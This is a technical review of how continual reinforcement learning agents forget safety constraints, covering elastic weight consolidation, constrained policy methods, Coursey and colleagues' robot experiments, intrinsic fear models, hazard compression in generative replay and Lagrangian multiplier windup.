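### How a new task overwrites an old habit

A gradient step moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the current data. Once the agent switches from task A to task B, those data come only from B. Training will then change a weight that kept the agent safe on A whenever doing so lowers the loss on B, because that loss does not measure the damage to performance on A.

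Suppose one parameter $\theta$ sets how hard a running robot drives its joints. The intact robot runs at $\theta$ metres per second, its speed limit is 3.2 metres per second, and training leaves it at $\theta = 3$. Then it loses a leg and runs at $\theta/2$. If further training rewards speed, $\theta$ will rise to 6.4, where the damaged robot runs exactly at the limit. When an engineer repairs the leg, the robot runs at 6.4 metres per second, twice the limit. It obeyed the limit throughout its training on the damaged body, but that training made it forget the safe behaviour for the intact one.

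In a real network, the settings for the two bodies share weights, and training on one body does nothing to preserve the settings for the other. The network could in principle keep separate settings, because it has many weights and can detect which joints respond.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It ties each weight to its old value with a spring, and makes the spring stiffer for weights that mattered more. While training on task B, the agent minimises

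$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2, \qquad \Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on B. The vector $\theta^*_A$ holds the weights at the end of task A, so $\Delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved since then. The number $F_i$ sets how strongly moving that weight is penalised, and $\lambda$ scales all the penalties.

The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. After both tasks, the log-probability of a set of weights is

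$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A, \mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_B).$$

The middle term contains all the information from task A. For a neural network, this term is too complicated to compute, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the spring-like penalty.

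The stiffness $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. For a policy, the agent estimates it from $N$ states and actions recorded at the end of task A:

$$F_i \approx \frac{z_{1,i}^2 + \dots + z_{N,i}^2}{N},$$

where $z_{n,i}$ is the slope of $\log \pi(a_n \mid s_n)$ with respect to $\theta_i$, measured at $\theta^*_A$.

Suppose a policy's mean action is $\theta x$, where $x$ is a sensor reading, and its actions have Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The Fisher information for $\theta$ is the average of $x^2/\sigma^2$. A penalty scaled by this quantity strongly resists changes to the weight if the sensor's readings were often large. If they stayed near zero during the recording, the weight gets almost no protection, however much that sensor would matter in an emergency.

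Penalising changes to every network weight equally works less well than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which scales each penalty by the weight's Fisher information, an estimate of its importance to earlier tasks. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of scrambled-digit tasks, equal penalties protected the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned both. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1, on a scale where 10 means human level at every game, because the agent never retained more than one game. With EWC, it learned several.

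### What the springs allow, and what they preserve

A spring resists movement without ruling it out. Put one on the running robot at $\theta = 3$ and let the damaged robot's reward equal its speed, $\theta/2$. The agent then minimises

$$-\frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{\lambda F}{2}(\theta - 3)^2,$$

which gives $\theta = 3 + 0.5/(\lambda F)$. With $\lambda F = 1$, the parameter settles at 3.5, and the repaired robot will break its limit. Keeping it at or below 3.2 takes $\lambda F \ge 2.5$. If the next task pays twice as much for each unit of $\theta$, it takes 5. A designer has to choose $\lambda$ before knowing what later tasks will pay, so no fixed value guarantees that an old limit survives.

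Several quadratic penalties can also combine into one centred on an unsafe value, because the sum of two quadratics is another quadratic centred between them. Two penalties of equal weight centred at 3 and 3.5 act like a single penalty centred at 3.25, which is above the intact robot's limit.

The more basic problem is that $F_i$ includes neither reward nor cost. It measures how much the old policy's actions would change if the weight moved, whether or not those actions were good. If the robot finished its first task running at 4 metres per second, the spring resists any later attempt to slow it to 3.2.

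### Three robots and eight algorithms

The 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues, the source of the coffee mug example, is the fullest test of safety forgetting. Its first robot, HalfCheetah, is a two-dimensional simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg. It runs intact, then without its back leg, then intact again, then without its front leg. It then repeats the damaged conditions, with an intact spell after each. Each of the eight spells lasts a million steps. The second robot, Ant, has four legs and loses the front pair or the back pair on the same schedule. Both robots incur a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit, which is 3.2 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.6 for Ant. The third robot is the arm with the mug, which spends two million steps on a job each time the job comes up.

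The changes are deliberately drastic because Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) had found earlier, in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, that one policy could often handle every condition when only mass or friction changed. The results below therefore apply more to broken limbs and new jobs than to gradual wear.

Plain PPO is the baseline. Two algorithms, PPO with EWC and PPO with experience replay, are designed to reduce forgetting. Three others are designed for safety and use different methods.

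Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) puts the cost limit into every update. From the present policy $\pi_k$, it looks for a new policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \bar A(\pi) \quad \text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\bar A_C(\pi)}{1-\gamma} \le d \quad\text{and}\quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the current policy's average in that state. $\bar A(\pi)$ is the average advantage of the actions that the new policy would choose, and $\bar A_C(\pi)$ is the same for cost. Both averages use the states that the current policy visits, because the new policy has not run yet. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* explains that such estimates match the true objective in value and slope at $\pi_k$. They become less reliable further from $\pi_k$, so the last constraint keeps each step small. *Constrained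 Policy Optimization* proves a bound on how badly any one update can violate the limit or reduce reward. These conditions and this bound apply only to the task the agent is training on, so an update can satisfy every condition and still ruin the policy for an earlier task.

Lagrangian PPO (PPO-Lag) puts a price on cost instead:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\nu \ge 0}\ L^{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) - \nu\, L^{\mathrm{PPO}}_C(\theta).$$

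The Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. CPPO-PID sets $\nu$ from the current and accumulated excess over the limit and the latest increase in cost. These three methods used a limit of 25 on the total cost per episode.

Coursey and colleagues also propose two methods that combine safety with memory. Safe EWC is PPO with EWC, trained on the reward $r - 5C$ instead of $r$. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged and weakens the EWC penalties that come from unsafe experience.

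### How they scored forgetting

Forgetting is the reward at the end of one visit to a task minus the reward at the start of the next visit, averaged over 20 episodes. Normalised forgetting divides this by the improvement the agent had made. For example, a robot whose reward rises from 0 to 2,000 and is 1,500 when it resumes the task has a normalised forgetting of 0.25. For the arm, success rate replaces reward.

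No score measures how much safe behaviour the agent forgets, though one could easily be defined as the cost at the start of a visit minus the cost at the end of the previous visit. The table instead reports total cost, summed over training and divided by the number of visits, which combines violations due to forgetting with violations by an agent that had never learned the limit. The values are averages over five random seeds and the three conditions of each running robot.

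| Method | Cheetah: final reward | Cheetah: normalised forgetting | Cheetah: total cost | Ant: normalised forgetting | Ant: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
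| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

### Do safe methods forget more?

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe methods tend to forget heavily and that memory methods without a safety mechanism tend to be unsafe. The table supports the second claim well. PPO with EWC had 16 times the cost of Safe EWC on the cheetah, and on the ant its cost was higher than that of plain PPO.

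The evidence for the first claim comes almost entirely from CPO. On the cheetah, CPPO-PID forgot exactly as much as PPO, and PPO-Lag only a little more. On the ant, both forgot less than PPO. CPO also differs from the others in ways unrelated to safety. It builds on TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and on the cheetah it used a network of 128 neurons where PPO used 32, with a learning rate more than three times as high. It learned faster than the rest, so it had more learned performance to forget. Running TRPO with the same settings and no cost limit would show whether the constraint causes any of the forgetting, but that run is missing.

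EWC didn't perform well either. Adding it to PPO left normalised forgetting on the cheetah at 0.242. The loss of reward rose from 591 to 694 on the intact robot and from 266 to 350 without the front leg, but fell from 1,124 to 903 without the back leg. In the 2025 experiments, Coursey and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 100. All six reduced forgetting compared with plain PPO, but larger values didn't reliably reduce it further.

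It is unclear why Safe EWC forgot less than PPO, because it adds both EWC and a cost penalty, and Coursey and colleagues didn't test the penalty without EWC. CPPO-PID, which has no memory mechanism, lost only 273 points of reward on returning to the intact cheetah, compared with 363 for Safe EWC. The penalty therefore quite plausibly explains most of the reduction in forgetting.

Low forgetting on the ant is weaker evidence of retention than it appears, because improvement from continued learning can mask forgetting. Most agents were still improving near the end of the sequence, and all but CPO earned more reward when they returned to the intact ant than when they had left it.

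### How much the costs can bear

Safe EWC's average cost on the cheetah was 393, with a standard deviation of 452. These figures pool seeds and conditions, so part of the spread is the difference between an intact robot and a broken one. On the intact cheetah, Safe EWC's cost of 433 (standard deviation 137) was clearly lower than CPO's 832 (standard deviation 89). Without the front leg, however, CPO's cost was 39 and Safe EWC's was 359, with a standard deviation of 613. Safe EWC has the lowest average because it did better where costs were high. The difference is clearer on the ant, where Safe EWC's cost was 312 and CPPO-PID's was 801, both with standard deviations under 100.

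On the intact cheetah, PPO finished with a reward of about 3,900 per episode. With the simulator's usual episodes of 1,000 steps, this requires an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second, so PPO must have broken the speed limit on most steps late in training. Its violation total for a million-step visit is only 20,007, which is too low to be a count of violations. The totals are probably sums of episode averages logged at intervals, which can still rank the methods.

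Low costs on the damaged robots, like the replay agent's, are mostly due to slow movement. PPO's cost fell from 20,007 on the intact cheetah to 903 without the front leg and 1,196 without the back leg, because a robot with a missing leg can hardly run. Coursey and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2025 for the low costs of their EWC agents on damaged robots. Therefore, only the intact condition really tests whether an agent remembers the limit.

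### The mug after a change of job

The arm provides the most direct evidence of safety forgetting. When its task changed from the faucet to the button, CPO's cost spiked, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The cost spiked again when the button task came up a second time. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as catastrophic forgetting of the safety constraint. Safe EWC showed no such spikes.

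The first spike can't show that the arm forgot how to press the button safely, because it had never pressed it. At most, the arm failed to transfer its safe behaviour around the mug to a new movement. The second spike is better evidence, since by then the arm had practised the task for two million steps. Neither spike was large compared with the cost incurred during learning. CPO's total cost on the button was 8,388, less than a tenth of its total on the faucet.

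Safe EWC's smooth record is hard to attribute to remembering safe behaviour, because the arm succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% under CPO. An arm that seldom completes a job has less to forget and may seldom reach past the mug. However, the results for each job suggest a worse problem than excessive caution.

| Method | Faucet: success, cost | Button: success, cost | Drawer: success, cost |
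|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90%, 289,831 | 100%, 4,296 | 77%, 42,504 |
| CPO | 65%, 106,108 | 100%, 8,388 | 90%, 91,957 |
| PPO-Lag | 4%, 30,671 | 28%, 121,709 | 4%, 14,895 |
| PPO with EWC | 79%, 236,857 | 100%, 39,557 | 85%, 114,344 |
| Safe EWC | 3%, 16,750 | 39%, 42,172 | 0%, 16,121 |

On the button task, plain PPO succeeded every time and incurred a tenth of Safe EWC's cost. Pressing the button and sparing the mug evidently don't conflict much, so a trade-off with safety doesn't explain Safe EWC's poor success rate there. PPO with EWC, the same method without the cost penalty, had about the same cost as Safe EWC and a perfect success rate. The average costs are noisy (the standard deviation is about 31,000 for Safe EWC and 78,000 for PPO with EWC), but they show no sign that the penalty made behaviour on the button task safer.

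The size of the penalty may be the cause. Coursey and colleagues (2025) set the penalty weight to 5 by dividing the highest reward on the running robots by the highest cost, which made the two equally important. The later study kept this weight for the arm. A violation on the cheetah has a cost of 1 per step, which gives a penalty of 5, but a mug lying flat in the arm task has a cost of 90 per step, which gives a penalty of 450. A penalty that large can easily outweigh the reward that guides the arm through its task. PPO-Lag, which adjusts its penalty weight automatically, did no better, with 12% success overall. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) describes the same two faults in Lagrangian fine-tuning of large robot models, which often leaves some violations in place or makes the robot overly cautious.

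### Why Cost-Fisher EWC stays unsafe

Cost-Fisher EWC starts from a sensible idea. If EWC preserves unsafe habits as firmly as safe ones, it should hold the unsafe ones less tightly. The method divides each sample's contribution to the Fisher information by 1 plus its cost $c_n$:

$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{z_{n,i}^2}{1+c_n}.$$

On the running robots, $c_n$ is 0 or 1, so an unsafe sample still counts half as much as a safe one. If the cheetah breaks the limit on every recorded step, the formula halves the penalty on every parameter, which is the same as ordinary EWC with half the $\lambda$. The effect is stronger on the arm, where a sample with the mug lying flat counts only 1/91 as much as a safe one.

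Even a perfect version of this weighting would not make the robot safe. A weaker EWC penalty lets a network weight change more, but the reward determines how it changes, and the reward still favours running as fast as possible. Safe samples don't help much either, because an agent that ignores cost has no safe policy to preserve. Accordingly, the method's cost stayed close to that of PPO with EWC on all three robots.

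### A penalty with no gradient

Coursey and colleagues also tried moving Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the loss that PPO minimises, by adding 5 times the cost to that loss. On the cheetah, this version had a reward of 2,036.6, a normalised forgetting of 0.242 and a total cost of 6,422.6. PPO with EWC had identical results, including the standard deviations.

They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but a weak penalty would still have changed the results slightly. The results were identical, as one would expect if the penalty had no effect at all. The measured cost comes from the simulator, and the software can't differentiate it with respect to the network's weights, so adding it to the loss is like adding a constant, which has zero gradient. A cost in the reward does affect training, because PPO raises or lowers the probability of each action according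 to the reward that follows. The identical row might also be a copying error. In either case, the comparison doesn't show that reward penalties work better than a properly constructed cost term, such as the one in PPO-Lag.

### Do large pretrained policies forget less?

All of these agents were small networks that started from random weights. Recent robots often use vision-language-action models, which have billions of parameters and extensive pretraining. Several studies report that these models hardly forget.

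The strongest figures come from *Simple Recipe Works*, where success on old tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points during sequential fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Adding EWC didn't reduce forgetting noticeably, and on one set of tasks it cut average success from 81% to 66%. The method keeps each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only a low-rank addition $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. Training the full matrices instead raised forgetting to 41 points, and replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations raised it to 79. Forgetting was 11 points with a small network of 12 million parameters, but that network had little success left to lose, since its average success ended 54 points below where it started.

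To see why size might help, the same study measured how strongly a new task's gradient $g$ disturbs old knowledge:

$$E_F(g) = \frac{g^\top F g}{g^\top g}.$$

The average Fisher information in the direction of the gradient, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so most steps that help a new task barely affect the old ones.

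Reinforcement learning may also reduce forgetting because it tends to keep an agent closer to its old behaviour than imitation does. An agent that learns from its own attempts can only reinforce actions that it already tries, whereas imitation raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, however unlikely the old policy was to do it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods in language models and robot models at similar performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, and forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.

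Reinforcement learning doesn't always forget less than imitation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found in a simplified model that imitation can forget less when the initial policy has a single peak, while reinforcement learning forgets less when the policy has several. A PPO policy with Gaussian noise has a single peak in each state. Coursey and colleagues' agents all learned from their own attempts, and most still forgot on the cheetah.

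Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that old benchmarks flatter reinforcement learning because the models may have met similar data in pretraining. On recent visual reasoning tasks, which don't involve robots, their models forgot substantially. Many algorithms include a penalty on KL divergence, but they compute it on data from the new task. What matters is the divergence on the old one. If the old task's score varies by at most $B$ and an episode has $H$ steps, then the change in expected score is at most

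$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per step in situations that the old policy reaches. The same argument works for a robot's cost, since it needs only a bounded total. It is a loose bound, however. With 500 steps, a cost of 1 per bad step and an average divergence of just 0.001, it allows 250 extra bad steps.

Physical robots also forget when they learn by imitation. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a large pretrained model on a sequence of five one-arm tasks and, separately, a sequence of five two-arm tasks. By the end, scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 81 points out of 100 in the one-arm sequence and 69 in the two-arm sequence. Mixing in stored demonstrations removed the loss, and keeping 2% of the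 data was nearly enough. The researchers suggest that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks are too alike and may overlap with the pretraining data.

Replay was also decisive in simulation. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two large models trained by imitation forgot almost nothing when they replayed a stored 20% of the old data. Without replay, their success rates fell by 56 to 76 percentage points, and EWC made little difference. One of the models could regain a lost skill with 6% to 11% of the original training, so it had kept much of the knowledge. This quick recovery helps performance more than safety, because someone has to notice that the robot has become dangerous before retraining it, and by then it may already have knocked something over.

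### Retained success is not retained safety

The robot studies measure forgetting by task success or progress, not by safety. A policy could therefore have a forgetting score of zero if its success rate stayed at 95% while its share of unsafe episodes rose from 5% to 25%.

Tests of single policies suggest that this gap matters. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated robots for excessive force, disturbed objects and similar faults. Among 15 tabletop policies with success rates above 90%, 18% to 28% of episodes were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) found that after a large change in the scene's layout, policies could still complete their tasks but became less safe. Neither result involves learning a new task, but both show that the kind of model that seems to resist forgetting can complete tasks while acting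 unsafely.

A robot that has forgotten its job may not stand still. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that weaker models failed more dangerously than strong ones. The running robots showed the opposite pattern because a poor policy was slow and so stayed within its speed limit, whereas a clumsy arm can still reach the mug.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) found in small-scale grid-world experiments that a policy can lose safe behaviour even with EWC. This has not been tested on large pretrained robots. A straightforward test would be to train one on a sequence of tasks, return to the first task, and compare its success and safety cost with their earlier values.

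## Forgetting hazards because they are avoided

An agent can forget a danger even when its task never changes, because it has learned to avoid that danger. Once the policy avoids the danger, the agent stops collecting new examples of it. Older examples drop out of the training data, the network's estimate of the danger drifts, and the policy may return to it. The resulting accidents supply new examples, and the cycle can start again.

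### Falling off the same hill

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described this cycle in deep Q-networks (DQNs). Like Rainbow, DQNs choose actions by their estimated value. They train on a buffer of stored transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

In a small problem, an agent can keep its estimates in a table, where the entry for a dangerous action stays the same until the agent tries that action again. If the agent uses a neural network instead, updates on safe states also shift the estimates for dangerous ones, and once the dangerous states have left the replay buffer, no training data corrects the shift. A huge penalty for accidents doesn't solve this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the accident.

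Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to show the problem. The player stands on a hill at a position $s$ between 0 and 1. Each turn moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward is $s$, so it increases as the player climbs to the right, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. The simple solution is to move right when $s$ is below some threshold and left when it is above.

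At $s = 0.98$, a step to the right ends in a fall about 16% of the time, and a step to the left about 0.1% of the time. But moving right is better over most of the hill, so a network without recent data from the edge will tend to favor moving right there too. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but after further training it always moved right. On the standard Cart-Pole task, the DQN settled into a constant rate of accidents.

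### How fast the examples disappear

If hazards make up 1% of the buffer when the policy learns to avoid them, a batch of 256 transitions contains about 2.6 hazardous ones on average. If the share then falls to 0.01%, a hazardous transition appears about once every 39 batches.

If an agent collects a million transitions, 1% of them hazardous and evenly spread through the data, and then avoids the hazard, the hazardous share of its replay buffer shrinks. In a buffer that holds only the latest million transitions, the share falls to 0.01% after 990,000 more steps and to zero after a million. If the buffer keeps every transition, the decline is slower, with the share falling to 0.1% after nine million more steps and to 0.01% after 99 million. The hazardous transitions are still stored, but uniform sampling rarely draws them. PPO has no such buffer, so hazards disappear from its training data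 as soon as the policy stops encountering them.

A low share doesn't prove that the agent has forgotten anything. The estimate can stay accurate without new examples of danger if training on safe states doesn't change it. Random exploration also helps, because the agent keeps collecting examples of what happens after a bad action, but it has to take bad actions occasionally to get them. A policy that has stopped training can't forget. The loop is a problem for agents that keep learning after they have become good at avoiding danger, and a lifelong learner should spend most of its time in that situation.

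### Intrinsic fear

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues proposed a second network, the fear model, with its own memory. The model's output $F(s)$, between 0 and 1, is meant to be the probability that a catastrophe will follow within $k$ steps of state $s$. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last $k$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Every training batch for the fear model takes half its states from each buffer, so a batch of 256 contains 128 dangerous states no matter how long ago the last catastrophe was.

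The DQN then trains towards a target with the fear subtracted:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s').$$

Here $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear term. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero, which made training more stable.

With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 40$, every agent on Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, a warning five steps ahead sometimes came too late to save the pole, so the experiments there used $k = 20$. The method was also tested on three Atari games, with each lost life treated as a catastrophe. On Asteroids, the agents with a fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives than the plain DQN. On Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often. On Freeway, the plain DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned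 to play. The Freeway result is weak evidence about forgetting, since the plain DQN had no skill to lose. The fear signal probably helped by giving the agent something to learn from in a game where points are rare.

The toy experiments show that DQNs return to catastrophes and that a fear model can prevent this, but not that forgetting is the whole cause. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the DQN, and this did no better than the plain DQN. The extra sampling should have helped if the agent only lacked examples, unless the catastrophes had already left the buffer. The researchers concluded that the agent needs to learn about the danger zone leading up to a catastrophe. They acknowledge that Q-learning with neural networks can also oscillate for other reasons. A DQN that received the same penalty at each death but had no fear model would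 have been a useful control.

Fear can also reduce reward. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, a perfect fear model lowers the best achievable average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is a negligible 0.005 with $\lambda = 0.5$, as in the Atari games. With $\lambda = 40$, as in Adventure Seeker, it is 0.4, so the theorem guarantees little there.

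Drawing half of each training batch from the danger buffer makes the fear model overestimate risk. Suppose one state in a thousand is followed by a catastrophe within $k$ steps. For a state where the true probability is 1%, a model trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples would output about 91%. The agent may then avoid many situations that are nearly always harmless.

### Hazard compression

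*Hazard Compression*, listed on the International Conference on Machine Learning's website for 2026, probably as a workshop paper, reports the same loop in generative replay, a newer kind of memory. A model learns to imitate the agent's past experience, then produces synthetic transitions for further training. The study tested the version that Wang, Frans and colleagues introduced in *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024). It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible transition remains.

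The agent trained with the adjustable Lagrangian penalty on safety violations that PPO-Lag uses. As the penalty suppressed violations, hazardous transitions disappeared from the buffer of real experience. The diffusion model was periodically retrained on that buffer, so it lost the ability to generate them too. The study calls this hazard compression and tracks it with DiffHz, a probe of how well the model still represents hazards. Under the penalty, DiffHz fell from 13.3% to 0.6%.

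The remedy was a separate memory that kept rare hazardous transitions for use each time the diffusion model was retrained. This brought DiffHz back up to 8.6% and cut violations by 99.8% on a simulated walking or running task with a speed limit.

The cut in violations is the more important result. A fall in DiffHz might only mean that the model was accurately copying a buffer with few hazards left in it, which would be harmless if the agent stayed safe. But the intervention changed both what the model remembered and how the agent behaved. The size of the cut also suggests that the agent without the special memory was violating the limit often, as one would expect if a forgotten hazard had come back. However, the result comes from one task, and it seems to conflict with the failure of extra sampling in the 2016 experiments. The results may differ because the new memory kept the hazards from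 disappearing, whereas extra sampling can only draw on what remains in the buffer.

### When the penalty runs away

On a second task, the same study found a failure that had nothing to do with forgetting. A Lagrangian method typically adjusts its multiplier $\nu$ after each measurement by the rule

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. The rule puts no upper bound on $\nu$.

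Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the cost is stuck at 125, and $\eta = 0.01$. The multiplier rises by 1 at every update and reaches 200 after 200 updates. If the agent then brings its cost down to 20, the multiplier falls by only 0.05 per update and takes 4,000 updates to return to zero. For most of that time, the agent learns almost entirely to avoid cost and makes little progress on its task. Control engineers call this integral windup. If the cost never falls below the limit, the multiplier keeps growing, and the huge penalties can destabilise the network.

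The study fixed this by phasing the multiplier in gradually and capping the size of the gradients. The agent recovered 99.6% of the reward of an unconstrained agent, and its cost fell by 76%. Reward and safety evidently conflicted very little on this task, so the runaway multiplier had been making the agent worse unnecessarily. However, a 76% reduction doesn't guarantee that the agent met its cost limit. A cost of 125, for example, would have fallen only to 30.

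Other researchers have tried to stabilise the multiplier in different ways, but none of their changes would put a lost hazard back into memory. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) describes the instability as a known problem of training with a multiplier and cites PID control, the feedback rule in CPPO-PID, as one proposed solution. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2026) adapts the PID rule during fine-tuning. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a term to the Lagrangian that makes optimisation more stable for policies that are diffusion models.

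*Hazard Compression* tells the failures apart using DiffHz and the multiplier. A low DiffHz indicates that the generator has forgotten the hazards, while a multiplier that keeps growing when DiffHz is high indicates that the penalty is out of control. It makes sense that DiffHz stays high in the second case, because the multiplier grows only while the agent exceeds its cost limit, when it is still collecting hazardous experience. The generator forgets hazards when violations are rare and the agent collects little of that experience.

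A multiplier can also fall too far, which looks much like forgetting. If the cost drops to zero in the example above, the multiplier loses 0.25 per update, so a multiplier of 2 reaches zero in eight updates. Violations then carry no penalty, and the agent may return to them even if it remembers what they lead to. DiffHz could also be low at that point. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter could hold the multiplier at the value that had kept the agent safe and continue training. If violations still returned, that would suggest forgetting.

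### Keeping hazards on purpose

Both remedies deliberately keep dangerous examples. If the designer reserves 5% of every batch for hazards, a batch of 256 will always contain about 13 dangerous examples, however well the agent behaves. Storing them takes little memory. For a known, unchanging hazard with a reliable sensor, such as a speed limit, this probably solves most of the problem.

A memory of past accidents requires someone, or some sensor, to recognise the hazard. Lipton and colleagues' method needs only to identify a catastrophe after it has happened, which is easy for a lost life in an Atari game but harder when a robot grips a glass almost hard enough to crack it. The memory also contains only what has already gone wrong. Lipton and colleagues count four kinds of accident on Cart-Pole, because the pole can fall either way and the cart can run off either side. An agent that has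 only dropped the pole to the left has no stored example of the other three. A real robot may need to have an accident to get each new kind of example, unless engineers supply it from a simulator or another machine.

Replaying a few hazards many times may also lead the network to memorise them without learning to recognise slightly different ones. With 50 stored hazards and 13 places for them in each batch, training replays each hazard about 260,000 times in a million updates. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about replaying useful but rare experience, and give it as a reason to generate new variations. But a generator needs enough real hazards to learn from.

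Replaying accidents too often can also distort the agent's estimate of how likely they are. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 in 99% of cases and −100 in 1%, for an average of 8.9, while a safer action always gives 8. If the agent replays the bad outcome until it makes up 10% of the examples for the first action, the estimated average falls to −1 and the agent switches to the safer one. *Replay For Safety* (2021) uses this effect deliberately and proves that it can lead an agent to choose actions with less variable outcomes. This may be welcome, but the agent's caution then depends on a sampling rate rather than a stated limit. A designer who wants accurate estimates can replay dangerous situations more often while keeping their good and bad outcomes in the true proportion, which requires storing near misses as well as accidents.

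Old examples can become wrong when the world changes. A robot moving at 2 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can brake in about 25 centimetres, so it will store a position half a metre from a wall as safe. If the floor gets wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, the robot needs about a metre to stop, and the stored label makes it more likely to hit the wall. New accidents would eventually correct that mistake, but wrongly labelling a safe position as dangerous can last much longer. If the robot learned on the wet floor and the floor then dries, it will still avoid the half-metre position, and so will never collect the experience that would show it to be safe.

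## Safety violations while the policy adapts to new conditions

A robot that learned to brake on a dry floor is unsafe when it first reaches a wet one because its policy has not yet adapted. Forgetting is not the cause, since the robot would still stop in time on the dry floor.

A change in conditions may affect the dynamics, the constraint needed for safety, or both. "Don't hit the wall" holds on any floor, but engineers usually give a robot a more concrete rule, such as "start braking half a metre from the wall", which may suit only one floor. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, distinguishes between obeying a constraint that no longer ensures safety and having too little time to adjust to the right one. The first failure is harder to notice because the robot can record no violations until it crashes.

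Coursey and colleagues observe that safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment. Some of the cost spikes in their coffee-mug tasks may be due to slow adaptation rather than forgetting.

### From a change to a corrected policy

After conditions change, a robot needs time to detect the change and correct its policy. Suppose a robot acts 20 times a second and PPO updates its policy every 2,000 steps, or every 100 seconds. If the robot needs one batch of data to detect the change and 30 more updates to correct the policy, it runs on a partly wrong policy for about 52 minutes.

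Exploration is riskier during this lag because noise that was harmless under the old conditions may be dangerous under the new ones. Suppose the robot always starts braking half a metre from the wall. It can stop in time from 2.8 metres per second on the dry floor, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only from 1.4 on the wet floor, with a coefficient of 0.2. Its policy approaches the wall at an average of 1.2 metres per second, with exploration noise of standard deviation 0.2. The average speed is safe on both floors, and on the dry floor the limit is eight standard deviations above it, so noise almost never causes a collision. The wet-floor limit is only one standard deviation above the average, so about 16% of approaches hit the wall.

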